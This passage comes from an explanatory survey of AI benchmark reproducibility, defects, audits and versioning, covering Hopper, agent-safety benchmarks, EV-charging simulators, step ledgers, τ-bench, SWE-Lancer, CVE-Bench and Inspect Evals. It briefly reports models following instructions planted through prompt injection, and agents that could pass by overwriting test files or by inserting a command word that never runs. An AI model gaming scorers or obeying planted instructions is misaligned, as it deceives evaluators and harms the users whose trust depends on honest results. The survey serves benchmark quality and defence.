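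Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data, compared with five of the 15 that shared only data. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applied these two rates to the growth in code and data sharing, and estimated that the reproducible share of experimental AI papers rose from 28 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. That estimate rests on just 22 papers, none published after 2016, and involved no new attempts to reproduce papers.

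AI agents now make much larger studies possible. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the agent had to reproduce one result the researchers chose in advance. A separate model then checked the agent's logs and outputs, so an agent could not succeed by copying the number from the paper.

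Two other projects took their papers from ICML 2026, another leading conference. SAI, a company that uses AI agents to review research, tested the 168 papers selected for talks. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed 105 reproductions. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives the base as the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, co-organized a public challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers (Abid, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*).

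| Study | Who repeated the work | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | One researcher, without the original code | At least 75% of claims | 64% of 255 |
| Gundersen and colleagues | Researchers, with code where available | At least part of the paper | 50% of 22 |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, with code, data and trained models | AI agent | One chosen result | 41% of 34 |
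| Salunkhe and colleagues, without trained models | AI agent | One chosen result | 27% of 33 |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, without code | AI agent | One chosen result | 15% of 33 |
| SAI | AI agents | More than 80% of claims | 8 papers, about 8% or 9% |
| Hugging Face challenge | People using AI agents | The full paper | 12% of 2,226 |

For Salunkhe and colleagues, the table shows the best agent in each group of papers.

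The lower rates at the bottom do not mean that research has become less reliable, because the studies set different standards and an agent that gives up early makes a sound paper look irreproducible. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, failed attempts used only 29 per cent of their computing budget on average, and none of the four agents came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Stronger agents would probably reproduce more of these papers. Raff, who applied one standard throughout, found no link between a paper's publication year and the chance of reproducing it.

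Missing material also accounts for many failures. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to inspect the code behind 100 randomly chosen papers. The agent retrieved code for 87 of them, but only eight had code it could find for every result it traced. 程 reports that four papers in SAI's audit relied on models that were no longer available, so nobody can fully repeat them. TruthfulQA users faced the same problem when OpenAI withdrew the judge.

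The ICML challenge comes closest to giving a rate of contradicted claims. Abid reports that participants falsified or contested at least one claim in 23 per cent of the papers. However, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so some of the reported contradictions may reflect mistakes by the people or agents who checked the claims.

These rates show that published results often have not been independently reproduced and may not be reproducible, so the absence of a reported fault is not evidence that somebody has checked. The rates do not measure how often a benchmark defect overturns a conclusion.

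### Two robots called Hopper

A ranking from one benchmark can also fail to hold on another when neither has a known defect. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares two versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The versions come from separate sets of tasks, OpenAI Gym and DeepMind Control, but both use MuJoCo.

DeepMind's version gives the robot an extra joint that the agent must control, and it keeps the reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Gym's version ends the episode when the robot falls, but DeepMind's continues it, so an agent can spend most of an episode on the ground earning no reward.

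Voelcker and colleagues trained three algorithms on both the Gym and DeepMind Control versions of Hopper, using 30 seeds. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn to predict how the environment will respond. On the Gym version, the two predictive algorithms did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind Control version, they earned no reward, while SAC earned some but still struggled. Researchers would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether predicting the environment helps, depending on which version they used.

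To look for the cause, the researchers stopped Gym's version from ending episodes early. MBPO then struggled, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before, so early termination cannot explain the whole difference. The extra joint and the different reward remain possible causes, and the experiment did not separate them.

The algorithms' history may matter too, because their developers all originally tested them on Gym's version and may have chosen designs and settings that suited it. Voelcker and colleagues note, however, that a newer predictive algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on DeepMind's Hopper.

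They found a similar problem with DIAYN, an algorithm that learns a variety of behaviours without a task reward. It had learned different ways of moving on Gym's Hopper, but on DeepMind's version the robot moved straight into a fixed pose and stayed there. DIAYN rewards an agent for behaviours that are easy to tell apart, and different poses on the ground can earn that reward if falling does not end the episode.

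Rankings do not always reverse like this. Voelcker and colleagues point out that rankings on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, have held up better when researchers repeated the comparison on new data. But their own result means that fixing Gym's Hopper would make its scores correct only for Gym's task. It would not show that the higher-scoring algorithm is better at making one-legged robots hop in general.

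### Agreement between agent-safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks for language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. In Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, twelve models took four tests of how safely they act when they can use tools:

- AgentHarm measures whether a model carries out harmful requests.
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email.
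- ODCV-Bench measures whether a model breaks legal or ethical rules under pressure to meet a target.

The researchers measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*. Without ties, it is

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2\,(n^3 - n)}$$

where *m* is the number of benchmarks and *n* the number of models. To find *S*, one adds up each model's ranks, subtracts the average total, squares the differences and adds them together. *W* is 1 if every benchmark puts the models in the same order. Four random rankings would give about 0.25 on average.

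Li and colleagues reported a *W* of 0.10, with a *p*-value of 0.94, so there was no sign of agreement. The calculation covered 11 models, because Llama 4 Maverick could not complete AgentHarm.

The figure rests on less evidence than four benchmarks might suggest. On InjecAgent, ten of those 11 models never fell for an attack and the other did so once in 50 attempts, so this benchmark barely ranks them. On AgentHarm, ten models scored between 4 and 20 per cent on 50 tasks, and most of their margins of error overlap. Recalculating *W* from the published scores, with a correction for ties, gives about 0.19, which is still no better than chance.

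AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, but every AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no InjecAgent attack did. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to highly capable models following all instructions, including planted ones. They also found similar rankings in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces, but a scoring error common to all of them would produce similar rankings too.

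Such an error could change the conclusion. Li and colleagues calculate the AgentDojo score by subtracting its "security" result from 1, so a mistake about what a high security result means would reverse the AgentDojo ranking. Correcting it would make Grok 4.20 the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks and raise *W* to about 0.56, well above chance. Nobody has reported such a mistake, but comparing a few of the models' responses with their scores should show whether there is one.

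Benchmarks can disagree even when their code has no bugs, because they test different kinds of behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 6 per cent on AgentHarm, where lower is safer, but broke rules in 45 per cent of its ODCV-Bench runs, the second-highest rate of the twelve models. Both results can be correct, so a developer who claims that one model is safer than another has to say which danger the claim covers.

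## Tests and audits that find benchmark defects

People found several of the faults in the six cases partly by luck. One user happened to wonder why an ant standing on the ground registered no contact, and one researcher came across the letter "I" bug while reading raw responses. Tests and audits are deliberate ways to look for such faults. Each covers only part of a benchmark, so one may easily find a fault that another cannot detect.

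### Eight checks on a charging simulator

In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own benchmark. It compares programs that send electric vehicles to charging stations in simulated traffic in Rabat and Tangier, Morocco. Like Safety Gym, it has a simulator, a reward and a count of unwanted events, though it does not measure safety. They found five defects, none of which made the program stop.

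The largest measured error was in the number of rejected vehicles. The code should have counted each vehicle that could not get a place as one rejection, but it checked the vehicle every simulated second and counted it again each time. In one set-up, it recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode for 75 vehicles, at least 125 times the correct number. Across four of the programs, the count was roughly 100 times too high in Rabat but only about ten times too high in Tangier, so dividing all the old figures by one number would not correct them.

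The other four defects were harder to see:

- The simulator's station breakdowns and the agents' random choices came from the same random-number generator. Agents that drew more random numbers therefore faced different breakdowns, even with the same seed.
- The code scaled a distance to between 0 and 1 and then divided it by 10,000, which made a penalty for detours almost vanish.
- A limit on the reward stayed on in an experiment that should have run without it.
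- The documentation listed 17 inputs to the neural network, but the network received 13. In a fixed set of 499 situations, networks trained with 13 and 17 inputs chose different actions about 16 per cent of the time.

Moumni and colleagues turned these findings into eight checks, none of which requires a full experiment:

1. Run two agents with the same seed. The simulator's events must be identical.
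2. Switch off an optional fix. Every part of it must go off, and the output must match a saved run from before the fix.
3. Give the reward function a known input. Each part of the reward must fall within a range set in advance.
4. Keep one vehicle rejected for several steps. The counter must rise by exactly one.
5. Count the inputs in the documentation, the simulator's output and the network. The three numbers must agree.
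6. Show every agent the same event. Their rewards must contain the same parts.
7. Compare the whole "fix off" set-up with a known baseline from before the fix.
8. Test each repair by itself before starting a full experiment.

If a check fails, the developer makes the smallest repair that works, tests it and starts again from check 1, because a repair can make an earlier check fail. For example, suppose check 4 fails and the developer corrects the rejection counter. If the correction also takes effect in the mode that should reproduce the old behaviour, check 2 would now fail, and a developer who went straight on to check 5 would miss it.

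Check 3 would have helped with Ant. A test that put the robot on the ground and required a non-zero contact force would have failed as soon as someone upgraded MuJoCo.

Moumni and colleagues wrote the checklist with the five original defects in mind, so those defects are not evidence that it works. The two new faults that the checks found when they rebuilt the benchmark are better evidence. One crashed the program when a station filled up, so it would have been hard to miss anyway. The other was a silent fault in which vehicles that had finished charging never left, so the stations stayed full for 585 episodes in a row.

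The checklist caught two of the five faults, a modest result. The developers found the others by ordinary inspection. These faults concerned how the program started its processes and handled its output, which the eight checks do not cover. In one, a run set up for a single traffic period used all three periods. Nobody has yet tried the checklist on another team's code.

Moumni and colleagues also checked whether the shared random-number generator had affected an earlier comparison of two reward designs, which had found no significant difference. In 56 new runs, separating the generators changed the breakdowns in every matched pair but had no detectable effect on the comparison. The earlier conclusion still held, though with seven seeds the test could have missed a small effect.

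### One record on each side of the boundary

In reinforcement learning, the environment and the training code are often separate programs, sometimes on different machines. Observations, actions and rewards pass between them, and a value can change on the way without raising an error. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) measured how well different checks detect these changes.

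In mutation testing, researchers insert faults on purpose and count how many a check catches. The result is only informative if the inserted faults resemble real ones. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) therefore based their faults on mistakes they found in 2,787 developer posts and code changes, such as wrongly set signals for the end of an episode. Gou and Lu also chose kinds of fault that people had found in real software.

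They trained PPO on four simulated tasks, including Pendulum (swinging a pole upright) and the one-legged Hopper. In each faulty run they altered one kind of value, for example by replacing an observation with zeros, repeating the previous reward, swapping actions between parallel environments or falsely marking an episode as finished. They altered a single value, 1 per cent of values or all of them, and also tested some other amounts on Pendulum.

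The most thorough check is a step ledger. A small program around the environment records every action the environment receives and everything it returns, including observations. A second program records what the training code sends and receives. Comparing the two records step by step shows where they first differ and in which value.

| Faulty Pendulum runs caught, out of 63 | One value changed | 1% changed | Every value changed |
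|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rose by less than a set amount | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| Final reward far from that of fault-free runs | 0 | 4 | 38 |
| Episode totals recorded at the environment | 13 | 18 | 15 |
| Step ledger | 63 | 63 | 63 |

Checking average rewards misses most of these faults because ordinary variation between runs is as large as the faults' effects. On Hopper, changing one value moved the final reward by a median of 197 points, while the standard deviation between fault-free seeds was 259. Many agents also learned equally well despite the fault. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both reward checks, 723 produced agents that scored within or above the normal range in a clean environment.

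A fault that doesn't harm the agent's performance can still make a comparison unreliable, because the reported numbers may be wrong. When Gou and Lu set every reward on Pendulum to zero, the training log showed a final score of 0, the best possible, but the agents' real scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

The step ledger caught all 585 faulty runs on the three tasks where Gou and Lu used it, and found no differences in 81 runs without such a fault. On Pendulum it added a median of 3 per cent to training time. The perfect detection rate is unsurprising, because they define these faults as differences between the two sides, which is exactly what the ledger checks for. The lack of false alarms and the small increase in training time are more useful findings.

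The ledger cannot detect a fault inside the environment. It would have missed Ant's lost contact forces, because both records would have contained the same zeros. It also misses errors that the training code makes later, when it adds up rewards for its log. Gymnasium 1.3 had such an error in one mode, where it left out the first reward of almost every episode, so an episode with rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 had a recorded total of 14 instead of 15. Recording episode totals at the environment catches this kind of mistake.

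Gou and Lu did not insert faults into the field for extra information, where Safety Gym puts its cost. A ledger used on a safety benchmark should record that field too.

### Questions that stronger models get wrong

When many models have answered the same questions, their results can help identify faulty questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If the total measures a single ability, models with higher totals should be more likely to get any given question right. A question that those models are less likely to get right is worth checking for defects.

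One measure of this is the item-total correlation:

$$r_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X_j, S)}{\sigma_{X_j}\,\sigma_S}$$

*X_j* is 1 if a model answers question *j* correctly and 0 otherwise. *S* is the model's total score, Cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1. Here is an invented example with six models and three questions.

| Model | Total score | Ordinary question | Hard question | Faulty question |
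|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.88** | **0.65** | **−0.68** |

The models' average total is 65. The three models with correct answers to the faulty question have totals 5 above, 15 below and 25 below that average, which adds up to −35. Dividing this by 51.2, which reflects the spread of the totals and of the answers, gives a correlation of −0.68. The hard question has a positive correlation because the one model that solved it is also the best overall.

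One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that wrote prices the way the question did lost the point.

The method also found faults in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. One prompt, written in heavy slang, asks for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" (a woman) to test whether the model will write a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and got better safety scores.

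To measure precision, Truong and colleagues asked reviewers, including doctors and a native Thai speaker, to check the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. They chose the questions using a related statistic, the tetrachoric correlation, which compares each question with every other question instead of with the total. On the benchmark where this worked best, the reviewers found real faults in 42 of the 50 questions (84 per cent). By comparison, a random sample of 50 GSM8K questions would contain about four faulty ones, based on earlier reviewers marking 88 of 997 as faulty.

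The 84 per cent figure is the highest for any of the nine benchmarks and applies only to the top of the list. Precision also depends on having many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, but they had only 41 for AIR-Bench. Newer safety benchmarks often have far fewer. HealthCraft's results, for example, cover two models in full.

If a wrong answer key causes every model to fail a question, the correlation between results on that question and total scores cannot be calculated, because the results do not vary. A valid question can also have a negative correlation if the benchmark measures more than one ability. For example, a safety test might contain mostly harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and a few harmless ones, which it should answer. A model that refuses everything would get a high total but fail the harmless requests,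 which could then look faulty.

### An agent that does nothing and a correct solution

Developers can check an agent benchmark with two simple tests for which they know the right score in advance. An agent that does nothing should fail any task that requires action, and a known-correct solution should pass. Carlini's grey-rectangle argument against Sabre used the same idea.

Both tests appear in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) compiled from earlier bug reports and their own experience in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The first part of the checklist requires that only an agent with the relevant skill be able to complete the task. The second requires that the scorer award a pass only when the agent has completed it. The third covers reporting, such as whether the developers published margins of error and the scores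 of trivial agents.

An agent that only returns empty responses exposed a fault in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In the benchmark's airline section, 38 per cent of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The scorer checks that the booking database is unchanged, so the do-nothing agent passes all of these tasks. It scored 38 per cent, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, scored 35 per cent.

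Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their scoring and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can hack websites.

| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
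| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | Up to 100 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 per cent too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (using a computer) | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |
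| CVE-Bench | Scorer looks for a command in a log, whether or not it ran | 32.5 points too high |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are worst cases, based on what an agent could gain by exploiting the fault. An agent that attempts the tasks honestly may gain much less. The OSWorld figure is the measured effect on one leading agent.

In CVE-Bench, one type of attack makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is correct, so the attacker can learn the contents from the delays. The scorer counted the attack as successful if the pause command, SLEEP, appeared anywhere in the log. Agents could pass by including the word in a query that never ran the command, which made the models look more dangerous than they were.

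Running a known-correct solution catches errors that make a benchmark reject good work. For HealthCraft, a script that transferred a patient correctly would have exposed the bug in the transfer tool. Maintainers should repeat this test after release, because 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks broke only when outside websites changed.

Passing both tests does not prove that a scorer is sound. SWE-bench Verified has a correct fix for every task, taken from the original software project, and its scorer accepts those fixes. But Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2 per cent of the tasks with incorrect fixes.

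A do-nothing agent is also useful in safety benchmarks because it does little harm and so may earn an excellent safety score without any skill or judgement. Reporting its score beside Safety Gym's Doggo results, for example, would show how much of the Lagrangian methods' apparent safety comes from inaction.

### How an AI auditor works

Checking thousands of tasks by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues used AI agents to audit 168 benchmarks. One agent downloaded each benchmark's code and data and recorded each task in a standard format. A second agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, checked for contradictions between the task's instructions, reference answer and scoring code.

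To judge how serious a problem is, the auditor imagines giving only the instructions to five experienced developers and asks whether most would write a solution that passes the tests. It reports no issue if they would, a minor one if they could work out the missing details with effort, and a major one if no amount of expertise would be enough. It must cite the files that support each finding and suggest a repair.

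The basic audit uses only the task's files. A fuller version also reads records of earlier attempts, which can reveal problems that appear only when the task runs. On average, the basic audit gave a major rating to only 53 per cent of the tasks that the fuller one rated as major. The basic audit costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark with 500 tasks.

The best test of the auditor uses faults that people had found independently. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed repairs to 22 tasks, in which Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate faults. The auditor, running on the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, found 14 of them, or 17 counting near matches. It also reported problems in tasks that the maintainers had not proposed to repair. Reviewers checked 11 of these findings and fully confirmed eight.

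The auditor found 15 of the 24 known faults in one scientific benchmark and 10 of the 12 in another. Only 50 and 41 per cent of its findings, respectively, matched a known fault. Some of the rest may be real faults missing from the lists of known faults, so these percentages are lower bounds on its precision.

The audit left out robots and other agents in simulated 3D worlds because its rules do not cover physics or simulator settings. The method would need new rules to check Safety Gym or Ant.

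### False alarms, blind spots and hard questions

Automated audits can raise false alarms. In one task, the agent had to find official web pages for 20 AI models, and the auditor complained that the answer key listed a private copy of one model's page. The human reviewer rejected the complaint, although it sounds reasonable. Reviewers fully confirmed only 63 per cent of a sample of minor flags from the basic audit, compared with 73 per cent of the major ones.

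False alarms matter little if a person reads each flag before changing anything. Checking a finding that cites specific files is much quicker than searching the whole benchmark, and the 50 questions that Truong and colleagues selected from each benchmark were a manageable number to check. False alarms do more damage when someone automatically deletes every flagged task, or reports the share of tasks flagged, such as the unconfirmed 42.2 per cent for safety benchmarks, as an error rate.

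More seriously, an AI auditor may share the weaknesses of the models under test. If language models tend to treat a false claim as true, the auditor may accept an answer key that contains it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor inherits the failings of its underlying model. On Terminal-Bench 2 it completely missed four of the 21 faults, including leftover files that let agents cheat. The statistical method has a similar weakness, because models trained on much the same data make many of the same mistakes.

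Using auditors and test models from several developers reduces but does not eliminate this problem. Simulator checks, step ledgers, do-nothing agents and known-correct solutions protect better because they do not depend on a language model's judgement. Dent's coded checks on HealthCraft's judges had the same advantage.

Audits could also remove valid but hard questions, which would make models look better than they are. Both methods partly protect against this. Under the auditor's rules, a clear but difficult task is not faulty. In the statistical method, a hard question keeps a positive correlation as long as the strongest models are the ones that solve it.

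That protection fails when strong models share a misconception. A question that exposes the misconception could have a negative correlation on a general-knowledge test even though its answer key is correct, and TruthfulQA's developers set out to write such questions. An automatic filter would delete the question, but a reviewer who checks the facts would keep it. Repairing a faulty question is usually better than deleting it, because the benchmark then keeps any genuine difficulty the question had.

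## Versioning, maintenance and correction of published results

Fixing a defect in a benchmark does not correct scores already published. Readers can tell which scores the defect affected only if the maintainers give the repaired benchmark a new version number. Unless someone also attaches a correction to the old result, readers may never learn of the defect.

### When a change needs a new version

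Any change to a benchmark that could alter a score should get a new version number, even if no one has checked whether it does. Checking means running models on both versions, which takes far more work than changing the number.

Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing language models, which the UK government's AI Security Institute helped set up in 2024. Its *Task Versioning* policy gives each task a version such as 3-D. The number goes up after any change that could make scores no longer comparable with earlier ones, such as a new prompt, different data or a bug fix that affects results. The letter advances when a change, such as a renamed setting, could break other people's programs. A reader can therefore compare a score from 3-D with one from 3-E, but not with one from 4-D.

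Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, related tasks share a changelog and get new versions together. Meta-World's MT10 had no shared version number. A sample entry in the policy lists version 2-B of StrongREJECT, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, with a fix to how the test selects its scoring model.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses illustrative scores to show how an unnoticed version change can mislead. On 26 February 2026 the developers moved MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, from 3-A to 4-B and raised a time limit to six minutes. In the example, GPT-4o produces valid submissions for 90.9 per cent of tasks on version 3, and GPT-5 for 95.5 per cent on version 4. Some of the 4.6-point gain may come from the longer time limit.

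A researcher can remove the doubt by running both models on the same version. Rerunning GPT-4o on version 4 raises its score to 92.0 and cuts the gap to 3.5 points, while running GPT-5 on version 3 lowers its score to 94.0 and cuts the gap to 3.1. The standard errors are between four and seven points, so none of these gaps would be significant. Running the new model on the old version is often cheaper when there are many older models to compare, but it is possible only if the old version still works.

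### The AntMaze fix

In AntMaze, the Ant robot has to reach a goal in a maze. Version 4 fixed two faults, according to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics library.

One fault affected a mode in which the episode continues after the ant reaches the goal. The old code moved the goal before calculating the reward, so the reward was zero for the whole episode even if the ant had succeeded. The other fault could start the ant in a place that already counted as reaching the goal, because a distance check ignored the maze's scale.

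The first fault makes every method score zero, which a researcher would probably notice. The second, which is easier to miss, would give every method some unearned successes, so it probably inflates absolute scores more than it changes rankings.

The developers put the repaired code in new files and released it as version 4 on 18 September 2023. Anyone who now finds an AntMaze score from an earlier version knows to check which mode the researchers used and how they chose the starting positions.

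The same library's developers had handled another change less well four months earlier. In FrankaKitchen, a robot arm does kitchen tasks. To bring the environment closer to its original form, the developers replaced the robot model, changed the actions available to the agent and removed some of the tasks. They announced these as breaking changes but kept the name FrankaKitchen-v1, so a results table that identifies the environment only by that name could refer to either one.

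Gym's later maintainers also gave new version numbers to several repaired environments. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* list fixes to the rewards in FrozenLake, the physics in Pendulum and the end of the final lap in CarRacing.

### What a result should cite

A published score should come with the versions of the physics engine, the harness and the scorer, including the exact scoring model if there is one, because the task's version number does not cover them. A reader who sees "Ant-v3, Gym 0.15.4, MuJoCo 2.0" can work out that the contact penalty was always zero, but could not tell this from "Ant-v3" alone.

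Exact repetition also depends on the library version. In February 2022 Gym switched to a different random-number generator, so the same seed began to produce different episodes. The change should not affect a method's average over many seeds, but it can affect any single run.

Harness updates can favour particular models. The changelog for Inspect, the UK AISI harness that Inspect Evals runs on, includes a fix for Google's Gemini models, whose long responses had been stopping at an output limit. On a task that needs long answers, this fix could raise Gemini's score without changing the task or any other model's score.

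The same model can score very differently on the same test under different harnesses. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because they came from different harnesses.

Batzner and colleagues have gathered more than 200,000 results into a common format, and most lack the details needed to explain such a gap. On average across the 31 sources and formats the results came from, nearly all records name the model, but only 27 per cent identify the service or software that ran it. Only 23 per cent give the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

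### What to save

Version numbers identify the software used to produce a score but do not guarantee that anyone can still run it. Researchers can save several things, each of which protects against a different failure.

| What researchers save | Failure it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List of exact package versions | An update changes scores, as MuJoCo 2.0 did with Ant | A package stops installing, as mujoco-py did |
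| Container (a file that holds the whole software set-up) | A package stops installing | Hardware or an outside service changes |
| Trajectories (every action and response in a run) | The scorer turns out to be wrong | The environment was wrong, so the agent might have acted differently |
| Raw outputs | A scoring model changes or disappears | The fault concerns steps that the output does not show |

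*Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) describes a public store of nearly 25,000 reinforcement-learning runs, totalling more than eight years of running time. Each run comes with its settings, the exact version of every package, the random seed and the command that started it.

A tool for the CleanRL library takes a run's identifier and generates the commands needed to repeat that run. The commands create a clean Python environment, install the listed packages, download the original program and start it with the same seed. Huang and colleagues show this for a PPO run on the Atari game Breakout.

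They also used the store to test a change to the way PPO estimates future reward. They took stored runs as the baseline, retrieved their code, changed that one detail and ran only the new version, three times in each of 15 environments. The change made PPO perform worse on Atari games and made little difference elsewhere. Reusing a baseline this way is much safer than copying a number from a paper, because the old and new runs share their code and package versions.

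The store's files are on servers run by a company, Weights & Biases, so the commands would fail if it withdrew the service. The case studies show that people can reuse the data, but they do not test how many of the 25,000 runs still repeat exactly.

Saved outputs can reveal faults that scores alone don't, because a failed request and a wrong answer can both be scored zero. Batzner and colleagues ran three models on 14 tests from HELM and compared each answer's score with HELM's published record. On one reasoning test, the official records for Pythia, an open language model, contained empty answers, all scored zero. When the researchers ran Pythia themselves, it produced real answers and scored low, but above zero.

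In another test, the official run and the repeat used different questions, although both followed the same HELM recipe. The researchers traced this to a change in how the data-processing software ordered rows. A comparison of average scores would have treated the two sets of questions as the same.

Freezing a benchmark or its scorer also preserves any bugs. Anyone who stays on version 1.2.2 of the robotics library, the last release before the AntMaze fix, keeps the reward that is always zero. Pinned versions are right for repeating an old experiment, but a new study should normally start from the repaired benchmark. Maintainers can support both by keeping the old version available alongside the new one, as Meta-World's developers did with their selectable rewards.

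### From OpenAI Gym to the Farama Foundation

Maintaining a benchmark takes work long after its release, when its creators have often moved on. In February 2018, OpenAI removed a group of safety environments from Gym because it was not maintaining them. It encouraged their creators and users to set up new repositories.

The Farama Foundation (2022) recounted in *Announcing The Farama Foundation* that maintenance of Gym itself had stopped by late 2020. In early 2021, OpenAI gave control of the repository to volunteers who had built PettingZoo, a similar library for environments with several agents. They found that Gym often failed to install correctly. By October 2022, more than 32,000 projects on GitHub used Gym.

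On 25 October 2022 the volunteers announced the Farama Foundation, a non-profit, and released Gymnasium, a copy of Gym that they would develop from then on. Its first version was almost identical to the latest Gym, so most users had to change only one line of code. The foundation wanted a neutral body to own the library, and it needed permissions over OpenAI's repository that it did not have.

Copying a library and developing it separately can split its users between two versions of the same benchmark. The Farama Foundation, which develops Gymnasium as a copy of OpenAI's Gym, warned about this because comparisons need everyone to use the same version. OpenAI had no plans to develop Gym further, so the foundation expected no split. Towers and colleagues report that Gym has had no updates since October 2022, while people downloaded Gymnasium more than a million times in April 2025. According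 to a notice on Gym's old website, Gym does not support NumPy 2.0.

The handover made the version 5 repairs to Ant and Humanoid possible, but they arrived only in 2024. Volunteers had done all of the foundation's early work, and it was asking for donations to pay its main developers. It now has 12 core members and maintains libraries with more than 400 million total installations. Safety Gym never had a comparable handover.

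### Inspect Evals and published baselines

The maintainers of Inspect Evals credit UK AISI, a government body, with funding the repository's development and upkeep (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for the coordination of volunteers, who worked in five-week groups to add new benchmarks.

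Before accepting a benchmark, the maintainers ran leading models on part of it and checked that the scores were within 5 per cent of the published ones. Larger differences were fairly common, often because a paper had left out settings such as the temperature. An older guide, Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, also asks contributors to publish a table of their own scores beside the original ones and to explain any differences.

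To save money, contributors often tested only 10 to 20 per cent of the questions or stopped at $100. This makes the 5 per cent check noisy. On 100 questions with a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a perfect copy would miss the target by more than 5 points about a third of the time. A faulty copy could also pass by luck.

A reimplemented benchmark can match a published score and still be wrong. Abbas and colleagues report that some original implementations had bugs, which a faithful copy would repeat. They therefore also read logs by hand to check that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks. They had to repeat these manual checks after each update and wanted to automate them.

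Inspect Evals has since narrowed the contributions it accepts. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* describes a London non-profit as the current maintainer. The project accepts code changes only from approved contributors and asks everyone else to report faults with logs that demonstrate them. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, it no longer accepts code for new benchmarks, but developers can list a benchmark in a register that points to their own code. This reduces the central team's work but leaves more of the upkeep to individual developers, who may stop maintaining their benchmarks.

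### A conference track for refutations

A new version number helps people who run a benchmark but does little for someone reading an old paper. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no way to attach an erratum to a paper. These conferences also lack editorial boards that could remove a clearly flawed paper, and authors rarely withdraw one after acceptance.

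Critics therefore turn to blogs, social media or less prominent journals. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had looked good because the baseline was badly tuned. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper about this, so recorded it only on Twitter. In another case, a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples had 2 per cent as many citations as the paper itself.

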